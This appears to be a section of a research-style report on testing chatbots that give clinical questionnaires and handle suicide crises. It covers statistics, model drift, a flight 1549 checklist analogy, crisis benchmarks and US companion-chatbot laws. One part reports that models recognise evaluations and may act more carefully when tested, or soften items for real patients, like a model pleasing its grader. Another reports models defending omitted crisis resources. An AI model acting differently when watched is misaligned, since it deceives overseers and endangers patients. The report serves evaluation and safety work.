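Kappa corrects for chance agreement. GPT-4.1 marked 31 of the 42 steps as present and coder 1 marked 28, so they would have agreed on about 58% of the steps even if they had marked that many at random. They actually agreed on 69%, which is only about a quarter of the way from 58% to 100%, so kappa is 0.26. The article's abstract reports the 0.67 but not the 0.26.

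In the second session, GPT-4.1 marked 20 of the 21 steps as present, while the human coders marked 16 and 17. Two sessions are far too few to establish a tendency, but leniency would be a serious flaw in a checker meant to catch skipped steps. The model that checked a care assistant's sessions for drift also missed half the cases that people found.

Models can do much better on narrow categories with plenty of training examples. Szojka (2025), in *Automated Question Type Coding of Forensic Interviews and Trial Testimony*, trained a small language model on 351,920 questions put to children in abuse cases. The model sorted questions into four types, such as open invitations and questions that offer options, and agreed with human coding 95% of the time. Deciding whether a question offers options is much easier than deciding whether a counsellor properly explored a teenager's motives.

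### Do the scores mean the same?

Fowler notes that behaviour coding can't always show whether a problem affects the data. To find out, the developer needs the same kind of trial that a reworded scale needs, in which people answer twice, a few days apart. One group uses the form and then the chatbot, another uses the chatbot and then the form, and a control group uses the form both times.

| Part of the trial | What it detects |
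|---|---|
| Random order | Changes that come from answering a second time |
| Control group | How much scores vary without a chatbot |
| Average difference | A shift that affects everyone |
| Limits of agreement | Large individual changes that cancel out in the average |
| Agreement at the cut-off | Patients whose screening result changes |
| Invariance test | Items that shift in opposite directions or relate differently to depression |

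Suppose the chatbot raises totals by 0.3 points, and people score 0.5 points lower the second time they answer. People who start with the form will score 0.2 points lower with the chatbot than with the form, while those who start with the chatbot will score 0.8 points higher with it. The average of these two differences is 0.3, the true effect. If everyone starts with the form, as in the HopeBot study, the chatbot can appear to lower scores when it actually raises them.

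The control group, who fill in the form twice, shows how much of the disagreement between form and chatbot comes from the chatbot. Suppose the differences between the control group's two scores have a standard deviation of 1.8 points, so the limits of agreement are about 3.5 points either side of the average difference. If the differences between form and chatbot have a standard deviation of 2.1 points, those limits are about 4.1 points either side. Limits that wide look poor for a clinic with a cut-off of 10, but the chatbot adds variation with a standard deviation of only √(2.1² − 1.8²), or about 1.1 points.

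If the developer will accept an average difference of up to half a point in either direction, a standard equivalence test requires the whole 90% confidence interval to fall inside that range. With a standard deviation of 2.1, the interval from 30 people extends about 0.63 points either side of the average, so the trial can't pass even if the measured difference is zero. With 130 people, the interval extends about 0.30 points either side, and the trial passes if the measured difference is below about 0.2 points in either direction.

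A chatbot can pass this test and still change which patients screen positive. Suppose 100 of 400 patients reach the cut-off score of 10 on the form and 100 reach it with the chatbot, but 20 reach it only on the form and 20 only with the chatbot. If 15 patients changed in each direction in a control group of the same size, the chatbot probably accounts for about 10 of the 40 changes.

The invariance test checks each item separately. If the chatbot raises the sleep item by 0.3 points and lowers the failure item by 0.3, the average total stays the same, but patients who mainly sleep badly will look more depressed and those who mainly feel worthless will look less depressed.

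### How many clean runs are enough?

As with the medical forms, small error rates add up. A chatbot that gets each item right 99% of the time will deliver all nine items of the PHQ-9 correctly only about 91% of the time, if its errors are independent. To get the whole questionnaire right 99% of the time, it has to get each item right about 99.9% of the time.

Errors are unlikely to be independent, since an upset patient may lead the model to soften several items. The same 1% error rate could mean that 97% of patients get a perfect questionnaire, rather than the 91% expected if errors were independent, and 3% get one with three altered items. Those 3% may be the patients whose scores matter most, so a clinic needs the error rate for each kind of patient as well as the overall rate.

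Suppose the developer runs 300 complete administrations and finds no departures. If the true departure rate were 1% per administration, the chance of 300 clean runs would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. For a health service that gives the questionnaire 50,000 times a year, a rate of 1% would mean 500 altered questionnaires. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean runs.

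This bound applies only to patients like those in the test. If 30 of the 300 simulated patients were distressed, the developer can say only that the rate for distressed patients is below about 10%. The type of patient matters, because the vague patient in the study by Liu and colleagues led to more altered questions than the others did. The simulated patients in the behavioural activation study were probably too easy. Clinicians rated their difficulty at 1.23 out of 6, and GPT-4o played both the patients and the chatbot. Some of the patients' descriptions included suicidal thoughts, but no patient disclosed any, so the high safety ratings are not evidence of how the chatbot would handle a crisis.

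Long conversations need separate tests too. A developer can start the questionnaire after 1, 20 and 60 turns of chat and compare the error rates. If the error rate rises with conversation length, the clinic can give the questionnaire at the start of the conversation.

Software that displays stored text avoids most of this work. *Combining Artificial Users and Psychotherapist Assessment* (Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues, 2025), an earlier account of the same chatbot study, points out that experts can review a scripted chatbot's messages once, before release. A model that writes its own messages needs testing across many users and situations.

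### When the model changes

The results of even a thorough test apply only to the version of the model that was tested. Providers update models without changing their names, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. Kaplan cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

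Kaplan's method for detecting such changes begins with a *null test*, which compares two samples from the same model. Any difference between them must be noise, so a difference between two versions has to be larger than this to be evidence of a change. The control group in a questionnaire trial serves the same purpose. When the method finds no change, it also gives the largest change that could have gone undetected.

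A clinic could rerun a fixed set of simulated patients after every update, but small changes take many runs to detect. It would need about 2,300 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in departures from the protocol from 1% to 2% of administrations. The clinic should also test the model with the settings it uses in practice. Kaplan fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. When the model reasoned before answering, its behaviour hardly changed until more than three-quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, it got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. A clinic that turns reasoning off to save money therefore can't rely on tests run with reasoning on. These results come from two small models and deliberate retraining, so ordinary updates may have much smaller effects.

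### Models that recognise a test

Testing also assumes that the model behaves the same way in a test as it does with patients, but models can often tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 746 transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use. If one transcript of each kind were picked at random, the models would rate the evaluation as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time. Among each company's models, the newest did best.

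A model that can recognise a test when asked about it won't necessarily act differently during one, and evidence on whether models do is mixed. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that spontaneously mentioned being tested refused more requests and got inflated safety scores. Kaplan cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which such remarks had little effect on behaviour. None of this research involved questionnaires, but a model that becomes more careful when it suspects a test might well follow the script during testing and soften items for real patients, much as a model trained to please its grader would.

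In tests with simulated patients, tidy sentences and a uniform layout can reveal that the conversation is a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that open models relied heavily on benchmark format. When the researchers controlled for format, the best model's score for telling tests from real use fell to 0.62, where guessing would score 0.5. Making simulated conversations look like real ones should therefore help, although the newest commercial models may detect subtler clues.

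The clinic can verify wording better by checking every real conversation, because it then doesn't have to assume that test results carry over to patients. The code can run on the clinic's own computers and keep only the result. Expert ratings are too expensive for every session, but the clinic can have experts rate a random sample of real sessions, with patients' permission.

Suppose the chatbot never departed from its protocol in 300 tests but altered the wording for 40 of its first 2,000 patients, a rate of 2%. At that rate, the chance of 300 clean tests would be about 0.2%. Either the real patients were harder to deal with, or the model was more careful when it recognised a test. To find out which, the clinic could replay the real conversations both unchanged and in the layout of a typical benchmark. If the model alters fewer items in the benchmark layout, its clean test results came at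 least partly from recognising the test.

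## When should the model leave the protocol?

The model should sometimes leave the protocol, for example by stopping a depression questionnaire when the patient describes a suicide plan. A clinic has to allow departures like this without also letting the model soften questions or give private explanations.

When something goes wrong, a model can keep following the protocol as written, improvise, use a clarification the protocol permits, or escalate. *Escalation* means stopping the protocol and passing the case to a person or a prescribed emergency procedure. The best choice depends on what went wrong.

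### The patient doesn't understand an item

Suppose a patient reaches the PHQ-9's eighth item, about moving slowly or being restless, and writes, "What does that mean?" Showing the item again does no harm and sometimes works, because people read quickly. Improvising an explanation is riskier. Explaining a word can improve answers in a factual survey, but it lowered PHQ-9 totals in the telephone trial. An explanation prepared by the clinic may also shift the score, but the clinic can measure that shift because every patient who asks gets the same explanation.

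If the patient is still stuck, the model should leave the item blank and tell the clinic. The blank usually doesn't affect the screening result. An item adds at most 3 points, so a patient whose other eight items total 6 or less can't reach the cut-off of 10, and a patient with 10 or more has already reached it. Only totals of 7, 8 and 9 leave the result uncertain, and a nurse can settle those by asking the missing item. A blank ninth item is more serious, because it asks about thoughts of self-harm, and a patient may skip it because they are having the thoughts the clinic needs to know about.

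### The protocol doesn't fit the case

Suppose it turns out that the patient's daughter is answering for her mother. Patients are meant to answer the PHQ-9 about themselves, and the daughter can't know how often her mother has felt like a failure. If the model carries on, the clinic gets a total that looks like any other. If it improvises with "How often has your mother seemed down?", it is using an untested questionnaire. The model should ask whether the mother can answer for herself and start again if she can. Otherwise it should stop without giving a score and tell the clinic.

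Most apparent misfits give the model less reason than this to leave the protocol. Suppose a man with a newborn says that he sleeps badly only because of the baby. The sleep item should still count, because it asks how often sleep problems have bothered him, whatever the cause. The model should carry on with the questionnaire and pass the remark to his doctor, who can allow for the baby when reading the score. Unlike the daughter, the baby doesn't break an assumption that the questionnaire depends on.

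### US Airways flight 1549

On January 15, 2009, an Airbus A320 hit a flock of geese soon after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The captain landed it on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later, and all 155 people on board survived. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), describes how the crew used their checklist.

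Airbus designed the checklist for double engine failures above 20,000 feet, where a crew has time to work through its three pages. According to the FAA's *Airbus SAS A320-214*, a case study by the US aviation regulator, this aircraft reached only about 3,060 feet. The crew ran out of time before the step that starts the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that supplies electricity, so nobody would have started it if they had followed the printed order. But the captain had started it before calling for the checklist. The NTSB concluded that this improved the outcome because it secured electrical power and kept the aircraft's automatic protection against stalling.

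The captain had good reasons for this departure. The altimeter showed beyond doubt that the aircraft was far below the height the checklist assumed, so this was a real broken leg. The step he took early was already on the checklist, and starting the unit would probably have done little harm if the engines had recovered. Meanwhile, the first officer kept working through the checklist, so the crew still had its benefits.

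The captain also departed from the checklist without noticing. He meant to fly at its recommended gliding speed, and afterwards he thought he had held that speed until he began preparing the aircraft for landing. The flight recorder showed that the aircraft was slower than that for most of the descent. The NTSB found that his difficulty in holding the speed on the final approach contributed to the hard touchdown and the fuselage damage. An experienced captain can be wrong about whether he followed a procedure, so a clinic shouldn't rely on a model's own account of whether it followed one.

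We also can't tell from one success how often such departures work. This one is famous because it ended well, and nobody has counted the flights on which a pilot took a step out of order and made things worse. The captain had seconds to act and couldn't hand the aircraft to anyone else, whereas a chatbot halfway through a questionnaire can nearly always stop.

The NTSB recommended improving the checklists rather than telling pilots to treat them more loosely. It called for a separate checklist for double engine failures at low altitude. It also wanted guidelines for designing emergency checklists that consider the order of critical steps, such as starting the power unit, and the use of "gates". A gate is a condition that sends the crew to the part they need, such as "if the aircraft is below 3,000 feet, then go to step 27." A clinic can build gates too. If the chatbot first asks whether the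 patient is the person answering, the model never has to decide what to do about the daughter.

### The protocol contains an error

Suppose someone at the clinic has pasted the PHQ-9's fourth item into the chatbot twice and left out the fifth. If the model follows the script as pasted, every total counts tiredness twice and omits appetite. Rephrasing the repeated item for the patient wouldn't correct the total.

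If a capable model silently supplies the missing item from memory, it will probably get the item right, but the clinic won't learn about the fault, and any paper forms printed from the same file will still lack the item. The model might also "correct" something that isn't an error. The PHQ-8 looks like a PHQ-9 with the self-harm item missing, and a service may have chosen it because no clinician is available to respond to that item. Adding the ninth item would undo that decision.

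The model should therefore report the fault and withhold the total, as an agent should when a warehouse scanner disagrees with the order data. The exception is an error that could hurt someone before the clinic fixes it. If the crisis line in the prompt is out of service, for example, the model should give the patient another number, such as the one for emergency services, and then report the problem.

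Errors like these can survive for years in documents that experts maintain. In 2005, Airbus moved its instructions for landing on water into the engine failure checklist, because crews had found it hard to jump between procedures. The NTSB noted that the combined version lacked a step for switching off ground-proximity alarms. On flight 1549, those alarms suppressed the warning that the aircraft was flying too slowly. The missing step probably made no difference, because the crew never reached that part of the checklist, but it shows that an edit can remove something important.

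### The patient is in danger

The PHQ-9's ninth item covers both thoughts of being better off dead and thoughts of self-harm, so people at very different levels of risk can answer "several days." That answer should trigger an alert to a clinician and a second prescribed procedure, with questions that distinguish those levels of risk.

A free conversation is a poor substitute for the protocol. One model might ask about a plan, another might talk about the patient's week, and a third might say, "You're not thinking of doing anything, are you?", which encourages the patient to say no. The clinician who takes over would have to work out what the model asked before interpreting the patient's answers.

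The screening version of the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, which many hospitals and schools use, has six questions with fixed wording. These are the topics, with a common way of sorting the answers:

| Question | Topic | Risk level if "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Wishing to be dead | Low |
| 2 | Thoughts of killing oneself | Low |
| 3 | Thinking about how to do it | Moderate |
| 4 | Some intention of acting on the thoughts | High |
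| 5 | A worked-out plan and the intention to carry it out | High |
| 6 | Attempting suicide or preparing for it | High if in the past three months, otherwise moderate |

Everyone answers the first two questions. A patient who says no to the second goes straight to the sixth, while one who says yes answers all the others. The clinic's next step depends on the highest level reached. For example, the clinic might have someone call a low-risk patient the same day and keep a high-risk patient in the conversation until a clinician joins.

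Asking the script's direct questions is also deference, because the model might otherwise soften them. The answers can't replace a clinical interview or reliably predict who will attempt suicide. The script should therefore determine how quickly a clinician responds, but a series of "no" answers shouldn't cancel the alert.

Because self-harm is the PHQ-9's last scored item, a patient who marks it has normally finished the questionnaire, and the total score is still valid. The conflict is greater if the patient writes "I've decided how I'm going to do it" at item 4, because the next question is about appetite. The model should stop the questionnaire and go straight to the crisis procedure. If the remark is ambiguous, like "I can't see the point of going on", the model can ask the second Columbia question as a permitted clarification. It then doesn't have to guess what the patient meant or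 choose its own wording for the most delicate question in the conversation.

### How chatbots handle a crisis

*AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026), a TIME article from October 2026, reported that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer people to resources. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), from the same month, gives detailed results consistent with this. It tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages, and each conversation came with a list of about ten things a good reply should do. Three language models marked the replies, and their majority verdicts agreed fairly well with clinicians'.

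The models fully recognised the crisis in 36,337 of the scored conversations, but in 35.3% of those they missed at least one action that the clinicians had specified, such as naming a particular crisis service. This rate was 15.9% for the strongest model and 69.6% for the weakest.

The researchers examined 200 of the conversations with a missing action, and 94.5% of those still offered some route to human help. If that sample is typical, models offered no route in about 2% of the crises they recognised (5.5% of the 35.3% with a missing action). More often, the guidance was generic or incomplete, or the model mentioned help early on and left it out of its final reply.

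Rein and colleagues also tested whether the models could tell what was missing. They showed each model its own reply and one that met a requirement its own had failed, and asked which was better. In another condition, they showed the model the requirement and asked which reply met it. For 85% of the lost marks, the model picked the right reply when it was shown the requirement, but not when it was asked only which reply was better. When resources were missing, 39% of the models' explanations defended the omission.

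The models therefore mostly understood the clinicians but disagreed with them. They may sometimes have been right, since a person who has just said that hotlines make things worse may not need to hear about one again. Some models also disliked the particular reply they saw, since they were more willing to prefer one written by another model. But a clinic that wants every patient in danger to see a crisis number shouldn't leave that to the model's judgment when code can display the number.

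Stopping the conversation isn't enough either. One commercial model returned nothing in 7.5% of conversations, apparently because of a safety filter, and didn't hand those users over to anyone. The filter also blocked mostly the wrong conversations, stopping 34.2% of those in which a user became increasingly agitated but only 0.8% of those about planning suicide.

The models in this test had only a standard instruction to be a helpful assistant, so the results reflect their own judgment. The test did not measure how well they would follow a crisis script.

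*VERA-MH*, an open-source test from the mental health company Spring Health, comes closer to checking whether a chatbot follows a procedure. One of its five scales rates whether the chatbot confirms the risk. The best rating requires at least one clear, direct question about safety or suicidal thoughts, and a question that steers the user toward answering "no" counts as potentially harmful.

In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Spring Health researchers Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) checked whether clinicians and a language model would apply these scales in the same way. Three clinicians rated each of 90 simulated conversations. Agreement among the clinicians, corrected for chance, was 0.77, and the language model's agreement with their majority view was 0.81. The higher figure doesn't make the model better than a clinician, because the majority view of three clinicians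 is steadier than one clinician's ratings.

All the clinicians worked for Spring Health, and they gave mixed ratings for how realistic the simulated users were. The agreement figures show that a developer can apply these rules automatically and get roughly the result these clinicians would have given, but they can't show that a chatbot with good ratings keeps people safer.

DistressBench and VERA-MH may reward different behaviour. The top-scoring model in DistressBench wrote replies with a median length of 747 words, compared with 320 for the typical model, and it fell from first place to seventh after scores were adjusted for length. VERA-MH marks a chatbot down for giving resources in an overwhelming way, and someone in a crisis may well stop reading a long reply before reaching the phone number.

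Both tests include users who only hint at their thoughts, and hints are harder to catch than a mark on the ninth item. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) describes tests by the company mpathic in which models handled explicit suicide risk better than less clear cases. A printed question about self-harm has an advantage over a sensitive conversation because it gives the patient a direct way to say yes.

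### What California and New York require

Two American states already require a crisis protocol for *companion chatbots*, which simulate a continuing relationship with the user. California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (2025), has applied since January 2026. A companion chatbot may not talk to users unless its operator maintains a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include a notice that refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The operator must publish details of the protocol and use evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation. From July 2027, it must report each year how many referrals it has issued. Users harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

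The New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) bans AI companions that lack a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal ideation or self-harm and for referring users to a crisis service. A neighbouring section requires operators to tell users that they aren't talking to a human, and Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) gives its effective date as November 5, 2025. According to Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, the state's attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, but users can't sue under the law.

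Both laws remain in force in December 2026, and both states have since added protections for children. California's governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on September 10. Operators will have to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Operators must also either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections for minors (Eichen and Leong 2026, *Adam's Law*). The bill's August text keeps the older duty to refer users to crisis services (California Legislature, *SB 1119*). New York's governor signed a ban on a dozen "unsafe" companion features for under-18s on October 28, and it takes effect on January 1 (Levy 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

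These laws require little for adults. A notice with a phone number satisfies the referral duty, and most models in DistressBench already offered at least that much. Mondaq's *California and New York launch AI companion safety laws* points out that New York's law doesn't explain what counts as reasonable beyond a referral. California's annual count will show how many notices went out, but not how many people should have received one or whether anyone called. Neither state's referral rule requires follow-up questions like the Columbia ones. The parental alert goes further by bringing in another person.

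A clinic's questionnaire bot may not fall under either law. SB 243 covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and exempts bots that a business uses only for operational purposes. A company that adds the PHQ-9 to its companion app would find it much harder to claim an exemption.

### How to depart openly

If the model leaves the protocol, it should make that clear to everyone who relies on the result. It should first say that it is stopping. For example, it might tell a patient who has disclosed a plan, "I'm going to stop the questionnaire here, because what you've just told me is more important." It shouldn't switch from item 4 to a chat without saying so and then produce a total.

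The model should then record the last item shown, the patient's words, the reason for stopping and the time. Code should also store the transcript, since the model's summary may be wrong.

The score also needs a label that travels with it into the patient's chart:

| What happened | How to mark the score |
|---|---|
| The patient asked to see an item again | Standard |
| The patient read an untested explanation of item 8 | Non-standard, naming the item |
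| Item 8 is blank and the rest total 8 | No total; between 8 and 11 |
| The model stopped after item 4, with 9 points so far | Void |
| The patient's daughter gave the answers | Void |

A patient with 9 points after four items could have had a final score anywhere from 9 (mild) to 24 (severe). A model that estimated the other five answers would hide this uncertainty from the doctor.

Finally, the model should hand the case over to a person. The handover is complete only when someone accepts the case, because a message may sit unread. Until then, the system should keep trying other contacts.

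Openness also makes it safer to give a model some discretion, because a wrong departure does less damage if nobody mistakes the result for a standard score. In the example for Heiner's condition, cutting the loss from a wrong departure from 5 points to 1 would lower the required ratio from 24.5 to 4.9, which even the less careful model meets.

### When nobody is there to take over

All of this assumes that someone will receive the case. Many people talk to chatbots at three in the morning, in places with no clinic, or because they don't want to talk to a person. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who died after confiding her suicidal thoughts to a chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. If a chatbot gives such a person a phone number and then stops responding, it may end the only conversation they are willing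 to have.

A service should arrange for someone to be available to respond before it asks the question. If a clinic has three contacts who each respond in time on 80% of occasions, independently of one another, all three will fail only 0.8% of the time (0.2³). At night they may all be asleep, so the clinic also needs an outside service, such as the American 988 crisis line, which answers day and night. A service that can't respond to the ninth item shouldn't ask it and can use the PHQ-8, which omits it. But patients may disclose danger anyway, so the service still needs a crisis procedure.

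Escalating also doesn't have to end the conversation. The model can ask what makes calling difficult and stay with the person while they call. VERA-MH's best rating for guiding someone to human care includes addressing such barriers, and the test classifies attempts to replace human support as potentially harmful. The woman in NPR's story had a therapist and a family, so a chatbot could have tried to help her confide in one of them.

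The objection is strongest when a person refuses every kind of help or lives somewhere without a crisis line. The captain of flight 1549 also had nobody to hand over to, and his own judgment mattered more because of it. The model has to keep talking, and no script can cover everything the person might say. But designers know such cases will occur, so they can script the most important parts, such as asking directly about danger, never helping with a method, and later repeating the offer of a route to help. Neither DistressBench nor VERA-MH measured whether these conversations lead people to seek help.
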